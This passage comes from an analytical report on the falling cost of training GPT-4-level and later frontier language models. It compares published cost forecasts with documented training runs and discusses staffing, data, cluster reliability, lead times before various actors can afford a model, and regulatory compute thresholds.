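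Scher forecast that in September 2026, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train a model that scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, about three times GPT-4's score. At October prices, that much compute costs about $360,000. If he was right, a model far better than GPT-4 now costs little more to train than Scharre projected for a GPT-4-level model, so Scharre's projection was too high. Checking this would require a compute estimate for each new small model and a score on the same edition of the index, since scores from different editions are not comparable.

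### ARK's $30 for GPT-3

ARK Invest has also forecast that training a model to GPT-3's level will cost $30 by 2030. To reach that from $4.6 million in 2020, the cost would have to fall 3.3-fold a year, and starting from MosaicML's $450,000 in 2022 gives the same rate. This is slightly slower than Scharre's 3.74-fold a year and much slower than the tenfold yearly fall that ARK reported for image classifiers.

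At ARK's rate, training a GPT-3-level model should cost about $3,600 in late 2026. There is no documented run to compare with this, but in early 2024 an analyst estimated that OpenAI could train such a model with about 170 times less computation than in 2020, a 3.6-fold reduction each year. That leaves 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-2. On H100s at October 2026 prices, this would cost about $3,500, very close to ARK's figure.

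The close match is partly luck. The analyst estimated the reduction without training a model, by assigning a range of possible savings to each of several improvements, such as mixture-of-experts designs, cleaner data and a better balance of parameters and data, and multiplying them. One of the improvements was OpenAI's unpublished discoveries, which are hard to estimate and unavailable to a newcomer. Multiplying separate gains can also overstate the total, as Gundlach and colleagues found in small models. Using Epoch AI's rates for the same four years, the analyst got a reduction of only 28-fold. With that figure, the run would cost about $21,000 in October 2026, and the decline in cost would be well behind ARK's forecast.

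The last part of ARK's forecast, that matching GPT-3 will cost $30 in 2030, looks the hardest to meet. If chips return to their long-run trend, $30 will buy roughly 10²⁰ FLOP that year. That is only about three times what Karpathy used to match GPT-2 in January 2026, but OpenAI used over 150 times as much computation for GPT-3 as for GPT-2. Methods would have to improve about 2.2-fold a year throughout the decade, which is an ordinary rate for large runs but faster than the 1.8-fold measured for GPT-2. A cost of a few hundred dollars in 2030 seems more likely. The forecast could still come true if judged by an easy test, since a small model trained on clean, modern data can beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks while knowing much less.

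### Forecasts of what the leaders would spend

Other analysts have projected the cost of the most expensive training run, which rises instead of falling. Their record is useful here because they extended growth rates in the same way. Scharre reviews several of these projections.

In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez found that the computation used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Carey used a similar rate that year to argue that such growth would have to stop within 3.5 to 10 years. He calculated that if it continued, the cost of a run would rise from $10 million to $20 billion, which he took as the most a private company could spend, in 2021 or 2022. Growth slowed even sooner, and GPT-4's final run in 2022 cost about $50 million, 400 times less than his limit. Lohn and Musser made a similar argument in 2022, calculating that the old trend would push the cost of a run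 above the economic output of the United States by June 2026 or, at the latest, May 2027. They suspected that growth was already slowing, and later data supported them.

Cotra did better in 2020 by assuming that growth in spending would slow. She expected the largest runs to cost between $300 million and about $1 billion by 2025, which was about right, or perhaps slightly high. All-In Predictions cites estimates of $100 million to over $300 million for several recent frontier models, and a report of up to $500 million per run for a model that OpenAI was developing as GPT-5.

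### Where the errors lay

In this table, "early" means that the forecast gave too soon a date for the cost in question.

| Forecast | Evidence so far | Verdict | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre: GPT-4-level for $4 million in 2024 | $5.6 million for a better model | On time, or up to ten months early | Definition of success |
| Friedberg: GPT-4-level for $5–10 million by December 2024 | $5.6 million | On time | Starting cost and size of the fall, which cancelled |
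| Chan and colleagues: about $10 million at the end of 2024, $1,000 after twelve years | $5.6 million | Late so far | Rate, which left out cheaper chips |
| Scharre: GPT-4-level for $250,000 in 2026 | An estimated $440,000 to $600,000 for a 2025 run | Undecided | Definition of success |
| ARK: GPT-3-level for $30 by 2030 | Only estimates since 2022 | Not yet testable, probably early | Rate in very small runs |
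| Carey's trend: a $20 billion run by 2022 | About $50 million | Far too early | Rate |
| Cotra: a run of $300 million to $1 billion by 2025 | Up to $500 million | About right | None that is clear |

The least accurate forecasts extended a few years of unusually fast progress. ARK based its estimate of a tenfold yearly fall in cost for image classifiers on two years of prices, and the 3.4-month doubling was based on data from 2012 to 2018. Extending the fastest estimates of catch-up progress now risks the same mistake, because they mostly cover the years since 2023.

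Wrong starting costs did less harm, as the formula for the affordability year suggests. Friedberg's starting cost was off by a factor of eight, but a correct figure would have exposed the error in his rate. The definition of success matters more as costs fall, because the cheapest models tend to be small and specialised and to match an older model on only some tests. Forecasters can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming the benchmark and the required score in advance, which neither Scharre nor Friedberg did.

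## Who has trained a GPT-4-level model so far, and what computing budgets leave out

By early 2026, at least one small company, one non-profit institute and one university had trained models from scratch that match the original GPT-4 on broad tests. Under the projection's middle rate, a mid-size firm could first afford this in early 2024 and a university in late 2025.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is the easiest comparison. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 at its release. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions published later in 2023, GPT-4 scored between 35% and 40%, depending on the prompt. Both comparisons somewhat favor newer models. MMLU questions have circulated online for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Several of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which GPT-4 did not do in OpenAI's MMLU test.

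### The record by class of actor

Olmo 3.1 Think has the best-documented costs. It is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. It scores 86.4% on MMLU, the same as GPT-4, and 57.5% on GPQA. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 used a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days to train the first version, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Ai2 then trained version 3.1 for another 21 days on 224 chips, which added about $230,000. Ai2 trained the model on 5.5 trillion word fragments in its main run, so the usual formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

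Ettinger and colleagues also tested two university models. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, scores 88.4% on MMLU and 64% on GPQA. It is the clearest university success, but they give no cost for it, and it could equally count as a state-backed project. They tested Stanford's Marin 32B only as a base model, before any post-training. At that stage, Marin and Olmo 3 both average about 77% across MMLU's four groups of subjects, so Marin may have needed only a round of post-training to reach GPT-4's level.

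Among small companies, Arcee AI in San Francisco released Trinity Large in early 2026. According to VentureBeat, Arcee had 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the preview version's scores as 87.2% on MMLU and 63.3% on GPQA. Training used 17 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

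VentureBeat's figure of $20 million for the single 33-day training run is almost certainly too high. The cluster had 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, so 33 days amounts to 1.6 million chip-hours, and $20 million would mean more than $12 per chip-hour. Even after prices rose in 2026, Nebius charged $8.50 an hour for a B200, a similar chip. The $20 million more plausibly covers six months of work on four models, including salaries, data and storage. At an assumed $4 to $6 per chip-hour, the final run would have cost $6.5 million to $10 million, which is within the firm's reference budget.

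DeepSeek-V3 reached GPT-4's level a year before Arcee's model did, for $5.6 million, but DeepSeek had the use of a hedge fund's chips, which few mid-size firms have. Arcee is closer to what the projection means by a mid-size firm, and its model reached that level about two years after the projection's middle date.

States could afford a GPT-4-level training run from the start, but the best-documented state project falls short of that level. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded 70-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training it took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The model used six times as much computation as Olmo 3, but scores only 69.6% on MMLU and 30.6% on GPQA.

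Part of the reason is that the Swiss team had other aims. The training text covered more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English, and the team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. The team had also not yet applied the reinforcement learning that improved many rival models in mathematics and coding. An English-language test therefore understates what Apertus can do, but a government that only wanted a GPT-4-level model would not have got one from this run.

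Individuals are much further from training a GPT-4-level model. Karpathy's $73 run matched GPT-2. Volunteers at EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022, using less than a third of GPT-3's training compute.

In this table, the costs cover computing only, and all but GPT-4's and nanochat's are calculated from chip-hours at the prices above.

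| Actor | Model | Training compute | Cost of the run | People | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | Not compared | 86.4% | 35–40% |
| State | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $12 million | 17 in the core team, 70 other contributors | 69.6% | 30.6% |
| Small firm | Trinity Large, early 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6.5–10 million | 30 employees, plus two partner companies | 87.2% | 63.3% |
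| Non-profit | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, December 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3 million | About 30 core contributors | 86.4% | 57.5% |
| University | K2-V2 70B, 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 88.4% | 64.0% |
| Individual | nanochat, January 2026 | About 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | $73 | One main developer | GPT-2 level | GPT-2 level |

These are documented cases, and earlier or cheaper ones may exist. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. Fewer than half were prominent enough for Epoch's main database.

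### A test of the fast rate

At the fast rate, where methods bring a tenfold gain each year, $10,000 should have been enough to train a GPT-4-level model by about the end of 2025. Ai2's smaller model is one way to test this estimate.

Ai2 used nearly the same recipe to train a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion fragments. At the reported speed of 7,700 fragments per second per chip, the main run took about 214,000 H100-hours, or $430,000 at $2 an hour. Before post-training, the model averages about 68% on MMLU, nine points below the larger one. Post-training raised the larger model from about 77% to 86.4%, and the same gain would bring the smaller one to about 77%, well short of GPT-4. So in late 2025, one of the best public recipes and 43 times the individual's budget did not produce a GPT-4-level model.

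A more specialised recipe might do better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with an estimated cost of $440,000, comes closest to a cheap GPT-4-level model, at least in reasoning. If GPT-4 cost $50 million to $100 million in mid-2022, the cost of gpt-oss-20b implies a 4.6- to 5.8-fold decline a year, and that of Olmo 3.1 implies a 2.2- to 2.7-fold decline. The middle rate of 4.2-fold a year lies between these two ranges, while the fast rate, which includes cheaper chips, is almost 14-fold. The true decline could be somewhat faster than these runs suggest, but it would have to be much faster to match the fast rate.

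For universities, the middle rate gave a fairly accurate projection. It put the cost of training a GPT-4-level model at $1 million in late 2025, when Ai2 trained one for $3 million. An error of that size makes the projected date about nine months too early.

### Staff and know-how

A price per FLOP leaves out the expertise needed to use the chips. The replication of GPT-3 shows how much that expertise can matter. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta's deliberate copy, OPT-175B, appeared about two years later. A core team of about 11 people made it in roughly 78 days, compared with about 25 people and 92 days for GPT-3. Thirteen models like GPT-3 had appeared by September 2022, and it seems no university, very small company or volunteer group had built one on its own. DeepMind, which already had the chips and an interest in large language models, took only seven months to surpass GPT-3.

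Skill has an effect much like a discount on computing:

computation in the final run = budget × utilisation ÷ (price × overhead)

Here the price is what a FLOP would cost on a chip that is always busy, and the overhead is the whole project's computing divided by the final run's. Suppose that an expert team reaches 50% utilisation and an overhead of 2. Four people with a couple of years' experience between them might manage 30% and an overhead of 5. From the same money, the experts get

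(0.5 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.2

times as much computation for the final run. At the middle rate, costs take one year to fall by that factor, so the less experienced team can afford the model a year later. These are rough judgements about what such teams could do in 2022. Better public software has probably narrowed the gap since.

Arcee's Trinity Large shows that even a competent team can pay far more than the price per FLOP suggests. At 40% utilisation, training it would have taken about 930,000 H100-hours, or $1.9 million at $2 an hour. Arcee's run probably cost three to five times that. Sirovatka and colleagues were among the first to use B300s at this scale and had recurring hardware faults. Some early versions of their training software did not fully support the chips, and later versions ran more slowly on them. They also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic when training became unstable,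 losing some of the chips' speed.

Wages come on top of this. Arcee's total of $20 million is two to three times the estimated cost of its final run, and that difference alone delays the affordability year by six to nine months at the middle rate. Besides Arcee's 30 employees, the workforce included staff at Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster and helped with the training, and at DatologyAI, which supplied the data and credits 30 people of its own.

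Some of this expertise is hard to buy at any price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* warns governments that losing one lead designer can delay a frontier project by months or even years. A university with a $1 million computing grant would face the same risk, with fewer people who could take over.

### Experiments and failed runs

Computing for the whole of Meta's project to copy GPT-3 probably cost about 3.5 times as much as the final training run. For GPT-3 itself, the ratio was probably about four. Cottier and colleagues later estimated a ratio of about 2.2 for a typical large model. The $3 million figure for Olmo 3.1 leaves out most of the computing beyond the final run, because Ai2 developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the large one.

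The smallest experiments are cheap, although a developer may need a great many. The largest models Ai2 trained to choose its training data had 1 billion parameters and used 100 billion tokens, and each run of that size costs about $800 on H100s. The 7-billion-parameter model, at more than $400,000, was a much larger trial run, though it is also a product. Arcee trained Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini before Trinity Large. The two smaller models together took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% as much computation as Trinity Large.

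Rehearsals do not catch every problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router decides which experts process each fragment. In the first attempts at Trinity Large, the router sent more and more work to a few experts while others fell out of use, and the model stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues tried several fixes one at a time, and each worked only for a while. With little time left on the cluster, they made six changes at once, including a new way to balance the experts' work and twice as many ordinary layers at the start of the model. The next run was stable, but they do not know which changes mattered.

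A team with a budget for exactly one run would have had nothing to show for it.

### Data

The text for training a GPT-4-level model can cost almost nothing or a great deal. Ai2 lets anyone download all the data for Olmo 3, including the post-training examples. If this data is enough for a university's purposes, the university needs storage and some engineering time.

Arcee wanted better training data for Trinity Large, so DatologyAI used language models to write more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing good web pages, for example as questions and answers. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. If we assume these models used 10 billion parameters per token, writing the text took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth of the computation used to train Trinity Large. An estimate based only on the final training run would leave this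 out.

Human work is harder to price. The developers of SEA-LION, a family of models funded by Singapore's government, found no good tests for languages such as Lao and Khmer and had to write their own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* points out that such work needs local experts and is hard to automate.

### Training after the main run

DeepSeek reported spending only $10,000 on post-training V3, less than 0.2% of the model's total training cost. The share is much larger for a reasoning model. Ai2 spent nine of the first 56 days on post-training, and the later extension brought the cost of this stage to about $670,000, or 22% of the cost of Olmo 3.1.

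Much of that went to repeated runs. Ettinger and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning has a less developed theory than ordinary training, so they had to run several versions to find good settings. They tried four learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model) in parallel, on 256 chips each. They also lost at least a day of the final five-day stage to unstable equipment.

The results justified the expense of post-training. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8% and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2%, though the test setups differed slightly. Arcee reserved most of its cluster time for the main training run, so it had time for only light post-training. Its Trinity Large model scores 24% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the much smaller Olmo 3.1 scores 78%.

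Buyers who care about reasoning should therefore add a fifth or more to the cost of the main run. A smaller addition may be enough to match GPT-4 in general knowledge alone.

### The cluster

A budget in dollars per chip-hour gives the same total for one chip running a thousand hours as for a thousand chips running one hour. The two are not interchangeable in a large training run, because the chips must exchange results after every step. Olmo 3's 1.4 million chip-hours took eight weeks on 1,024 H100s and would have taken almost 20 years on a single server with eight.

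Large clusters lose time in two ways. The first is communication between chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that each chip did only 80% as much useful work when they used 4,096 chips instead of 32 on the same task.

Breakdowns take up more chip time. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1-405B, or about one every three hours, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* attributes more than half to the chips or their memory. After each one, the developer has to go back to the last saved copy of the model. Olmo 3's main run used about 980,000 chip-hours, a quarter more than the 780,000 it would have needed at its normal speed. The Swiss team's 6 million chip-hours leave out failures and restarts. The team thinks a realistic schedule, even with everything it has learned, is 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which is almost 50% more.

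The Swiss team also had help that few teams that rent computing power get. Engineers at the supercomputing centre traced slowdowns to a bug in the chips' driver software, patched the operating system to stop crashes, and kept spare machines ready to replace broken ones.

Small customers may be unable to rent such a cluster at all, as SemiAnalysis found when it looked for only 64 chips in early 2026. This barrier matters most for universities and firms that want to train a model soon after it becomes affordable. It should hardly matter for individuals, because at the middle rate a GPT-4-level run will need only about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP by the end of 2028, when its cost falls to $10,000. A server with eight H100s could do that in about ten weeks.

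### Secret methods and how they spread

*Buy versus Build an LLM* describes many of the most effective techniques as proprietary or poorly documented, which makes projects riskier for teams without long experience. If outsiders' methods are a year behind the leaders', and methods improve threefold a year, outsiders need three times as much computation. At the middle rate, this delays them by about nine months.

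The projection may already include part of the delay caused by secrecy. Estimates of how fast methods improve rely heavily on models whose training compute is public or can be estimated, and many of these models come from developers who publish their methods. Secrecy would make the projected dates too early mainly if companies became more secretive than they were when researchers collected the data.

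Secrecy has also worked poorly so far. Trinity Large mostly combines ideas that other developers published. The design of its experts and much of its procedure for splitting text into fragments come from DeepSeek, and its schedule for processing larger batches of text roughly follows one from MiniMax. Sirovatka and colleagues could even compare one of their settings with the same setting in xAI's Grok-1 and Grok-2, because the model files that xAI released contain it. Developers can also imitate a model by training on its outputs. Arcee generated some of its post-training examples with stronger "teacher" models, so a developer that sells access to a model may be helping its competitors train theirs.

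Ai2 has shared the most. It released Olmo 3's code, data, training logs and intermediate versions, so a newcomer can skip most of the experiments and repeat the run. Repeating it in October 2026, including the extension, would cost about $4 million. That is more than it cost Ai2, because H100 rents have risen to $2.74 an hour.

The open recipe does not seem far behind less open ones. Olmo 3.1 comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, on most of the tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran, and Ai2 used about a sixth as much training text. Secrecy about training methods is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to reaching GPT-4's level. It may still be an obstacle to matching newer capabilities, since none of these comparisons includes the leading closed models.

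GPT-3's history suggests that information was not the main constraint even in 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in some detail, but EleutherAI, which set out to copy the model, lacked the computing power. Large companies were also slow when they gave the work little attention. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, more than twice as long as DeepMind.

### Using or adapting someone else's model

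In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The lag was longer for GPT-4, but Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B in 2024, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured its MMLU score at 86.6%. Individuals who can run a model of that size have therefore had access to GPT-4's general level of performance since 2024, about four years before the middle date for training a model of that level with $10,000.

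The SEA-LION models show how little it can cost to adapt an open-weight model. To make Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, developers trained one of Meta's Llama models on another 200 billion tokens to improve its handling of Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 76,000 chip-hours for this, or about $150,000 at $2 an hour. Meta used about 6.4 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 70B, so the adaptation took about 1.2% as much chip time.

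The developers built a smaller related model, with 9 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma. The same guide lists only 1,350 H100-hours for it, which cannot be right, because training would have required more than twice the chips' maximum speed. The developers used eight chips, so the figure is probably the number of hours the whole server ran. The total would then be 10,800 chip-hours, costing about $22,000, which is more than the individual's budget but an amount almost any university laboratory could afford.

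The four-month lag is an average, and it depends on which capabilities developers choose to release, which could change. A company might publish a model that is good at mathematics and withhold one that is good at finding software flaws. Open-weight developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, in which case the lag in practical use is longer than the lag in scores.

### When training from scratch still matters

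Some properties of a model are hard to change after the main run. The Swiss team removed the documents of website owners who had opted out, and changed the training procedure so that the model would memorise less of its training text. A government that adapts somebody else's model cannot do either, and usually cannot find out what the original developer used. Companies with strict rules on licensing or on the origin of their software have a similar problem, which Arcee gives as one of its reasons for building Trinity.

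Language is a weaker reason to train a model from scratch, because a government can add languages to an existing model for a small fraction of the cost of a new one, as SEA-LION shows. Training from scratch makes more sense for the hundreds of languages that most developers leave out, because the way a model splits text into fragments is fixed early and may suit those languages poorly.

Researchers who study training need access to the whole process. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning seemed to improve a model even when the rewards were meaningless. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions in its earlier training, but nobody can check this unless the developer has published the data.

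The year in which outsiders can afford to train a model matters most when every developer with a given capability refuses to release it. Outsiders then cannot download the model, and if the developers also restrict API access, outsiders cannot train on its outputs either. They have to wait until they can afford their own training run, and the slow rate is the better basis for estimating that wait.

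## Projecting later frontier models and the time left to prepare

Since GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train, the leading developers have spent several times as much on single training runs. The same formula gives the affordability year for these later models, but outsiders know less about what they cost.

### Scharre's figures for 2026 and 2028

Scharre assumes that the cost of the largest final training run doubles every 9.7 months, or grows about 2.4-fold a year, rising from $50 million in 2022 to $1.5 billion in 2026. At the rates of improvement he assumes for chips and training methods, a model as capable as the 2026 one would cost $30 million to train in 2029 and $2 million in 2031. He projects that a frontier run will cost $10 billion in 2028, and that another developer could match it for $160 million in 2031 and $10 million in 2033.

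The 2028 figures are slightly inconsistent, because at his rates $10 billion falls to $190 million in three years. His growth rate gives $8.6 billion for 2028, which he rounds to $10 billion in the text and $9 billion in a chart, but he seems to calculate the later costs from the unrounded number.

His figures for an actor cut off from new chips contain a larger error. Matching the 2026 model immediately would cost such an actor over $10 billion, and he writes that better methods alone would reduce this to around $50 million in 2030. But a fall of about 200-fold in four years also requires better chips. Methods alone reduce the cost 52-fold, to about $210 million, so the actor would have to wait roughly another year and a half for the cost to reach $50 million.

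Scharre also considers slower growth in the leaders' spending, with the doubling time lengthening by 1.5 months each year. A frontier run would then cost $1.2 billion in 2027 and $4.3 billion in 2030, compared with $50 billion in 2030 under constant growth.

### What a frontier run costs in 2026

No leading developer seems to have published the cost of training a closed model in 2026. The best outside estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* that it cost about $490 million. That falls between Scharre's two projections for 2025, which are about $650 million and, on his slower path, about $410 million. His projection for computation was also close. It reaches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about that much, the most of any known run.

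The record had not risen much a year later. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is closer to the $720 million or so that Scharre's slower path gives for 2026 than to his $1.5 billion. However, Epoch's figures cover energy and the hardware's depreciation, and renting the hardware costs more. Renting H100s for Grok 4's computation at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour would cost about $960 million.

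A larger run may also have gone unreported. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $1.5 billion would be about 15% of one quarter's spending. This shows only that a leading company could pay for such a run. Companies use most of their computing for other things, even within research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total.

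Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. Applied to GPT-4's $50 million, that rate would put a 2026 run at $7.5 billion, far above any published estimate. The projection is too high because GPT-4 was well ahead of the trend, so later models needed less growth to keep up with it. Epoch's fivefold yearly growth in training compute, counted from GPT-3, gives only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for mid-2022, well below what GPT-4 used.

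A reasonable cost estimate for the largest training runs of 2026 is therefore $500 million to $1.5 billion. At Scharre's rates, a run at the high end, which costs three times as much, would become affordable to each group about ten months later than one at the low end.

### A recent model with a stated cost

Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a correction that Willison quotes. Anthropic released the model in February 2025.

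If this means $20 million to $50 million, and the cost falls at the middle rate of 4.2-fold a year, a mid-size firm with $10 million could afford an equally capable model between August 2025 and spring 2026. The university could afford one between spring and late 2027, and the individual with $10,000 between mid-2030 and early 2031. The uncertainty about the starting cost moves each date by less than eight months. The rate matters far more for the individual, who could afford the run in 2028 at the fast rate but not until 2032 or 2033 at the slow one.

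### Lead time

The useful quantity for a government or a defender is the lead time, the number of years from the first model with a capability until a given class of actor can afford to train one.

The affordability formula gives the time left to prepare before a class of actor can afford to train a model with a given capability, if the starting cost is that of the first model that had it. At Scharre's rates, each tenfold rise in that cost adds about 1.7 years for every class of actor.

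The table gives lead times in years at those rates.

| Cost of the first model | State, $100 million | Firm, $10 million | University, $1 million | Individual, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (GPT-4) | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| $500 million (about Grok 4) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| $1.5 billion (Scharre, 2026) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| $10 billion (Scharre, 2028) | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 |

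Lead times grow only while the leaders keep raising their spending. If their spending grows 2.4-fold a year, a frontier model trained one year later has a lead time about eight months longer, so the university can afford it about 20 months after it could afford the earlier model.

These figures depend on the rate as much as the earlier ones did. For the $1.5 billion model, the individual's lead time is nearly 12 years at the slow rate and four and a half at the fast one. A limit on chip improvement could also lengthen the longer waits. An individual could match the $10 billion model of 2028 in late 2038 if both trends continued, but not until about 2041 if chips stopped improving in 2031.

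A company behind the frontier may save more on the whole project than on the final run because, as Denain and Wu point out, it can learn which ideas work and skip many experiments. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on all its computing for research and development as on its final runs, while MiniMax spent only 4.4 times as much. A saving of that size would shorten the lead time for a whole project by about eight months. But another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had a ratio of eight, and MiniMax's would be about the same without its Hailuo models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

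Lead time in this sense is how long outsiders must wait if nobody shares the capability, but they have rarely had to wait that long. Scharre reports that an open-source equivalent of GPT-3 appeared after 14 months and one of GPT-3.5 after seven. At his rates, an individual with $10,000 would have had to wait more than four and a half years to train GPT-3. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average.

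Theft could end the lead even sooner. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups may try to steal a model's parameters. They also note that developers may not discover a dangerous capability until after a model's release. If a developer takes a year to notice it, there is one year less to prepare.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Scharre examines the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which was 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about the models, their possible hazards and the safety tests done on them.

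He estimates that a run of this size cost $155 million in 2024. Only better chips make a 10²⁶ FLOP run cheaper, because better methods don't change the number of operations in it. Its cost therefore falls slowly, to $30 million in 2029. The cost of matching a 2024 model trained with that much computation falls much faster, to around $10 million in 2026 and under $1 million in 2028, because better methods would also have reduced the computation needed, to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, one-fiftieth of the threshold.

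The first of these declines has stalled for renters. At Scharre's chip rate, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $80 million in 2026, but at the October price it costs about $190 million on H100s, more than he estimated for 2024. High rents keep smaller developers below the threshold for longer, but better methods can still bring the same capability below it.

A model at GPT-4's level can already be trained with less compute than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 took about twice that amount, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which matches it on MMLU, took a ninth of it.

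A regulator who wants to keep covering a particular capability therefore has to lower the threshold as methods improve. Scharre says this could be justified if 10²⁶ FLOP models turned out to be dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. A regulator who cares only about the newest models has to raise the threshold. Leaving it at 10²⁶ FLOP can also make sense. Scharre projects that frontier models will reach 10²⁸ FLOP in the late 2020s, and developers who stay below the threshold would need about five years of better methods to match them. The rule would then cover few developers, because a run above the threshold would still cost tens of millions of dollars.

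President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its threshold, in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a 2025 law on frontier developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. A training run of that size costs about $19 million at October 2026 prices, which some firms can afford as well as states.

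### Whether small budgets catch up

Lead time measures how long only a few developers have a given capability. By the time it spreads, the leaders may have much stronger models. Pilz and colleagues expect that advantage to last, while Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets will nearly catch up.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold. Effective computation therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the developer with a constant $1,000, and 14-fold for the leader, whose spending also rises. Their formula for prediction error then gives the gap after *t* years:

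gap = 1070 *C*₀^(−0.155) × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

Here *C*₀ is the computation both start with, 10²⁰ FLOP for $1,000. The gap is zero at first, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. *C*₀ affects the size of the gap but not when it peaks. A developer that had spent GPT-4's $50 million each year since mid-2022 would have been furthest behind in late 2025 and would now be catching up.

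The timing depends heavily on the exponent, 0.155. With the 0.057 from an older scaling law, returns diminish more slowly and the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also extend the model to tasks that require several correct answers in a row, and find that the leader's advantage lasts longer the more answers a task requires.

Even a small gap in prediction error may be easy to notice. In their calculation, the number of word fragments an ideal observer needs to be 95% sure which of two models predicts text better is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 13 fragments when the gap peaks and only about 220 after twenty years, though a human reader would need many more. Their strongest evidence for convergence is that models that are cheap to use quickly caught up with the best models on a benchmark. But a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train, so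 this is weak evidence about small training budgets.

The argument's main weakness is still its assumption that models only imitate human text. Developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and recent results suggest that this speeds up progress. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the paper for general readers, suggests that the leaders' advantage may already have peaked. That is hard to reconcile with the index figures.

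Pilz and colleagues doubt that most uses of AI are near a performance ceiling, and cite a study that found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment. They add that a small lead can be very valuable when the goal is to beat an opponent, as in trading or a lawsuit. Gundlach and colleagues largely agree about adversarial settings, so the two papers are closest on the cases that matter most for security. A small budget may eventually be enough for a task with a fixed standard of success, such as following a known recipe for a toxin, but in a contest between an attacker and a defender, the side with more computation may stay ahead for much longer.

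### Using the lead time

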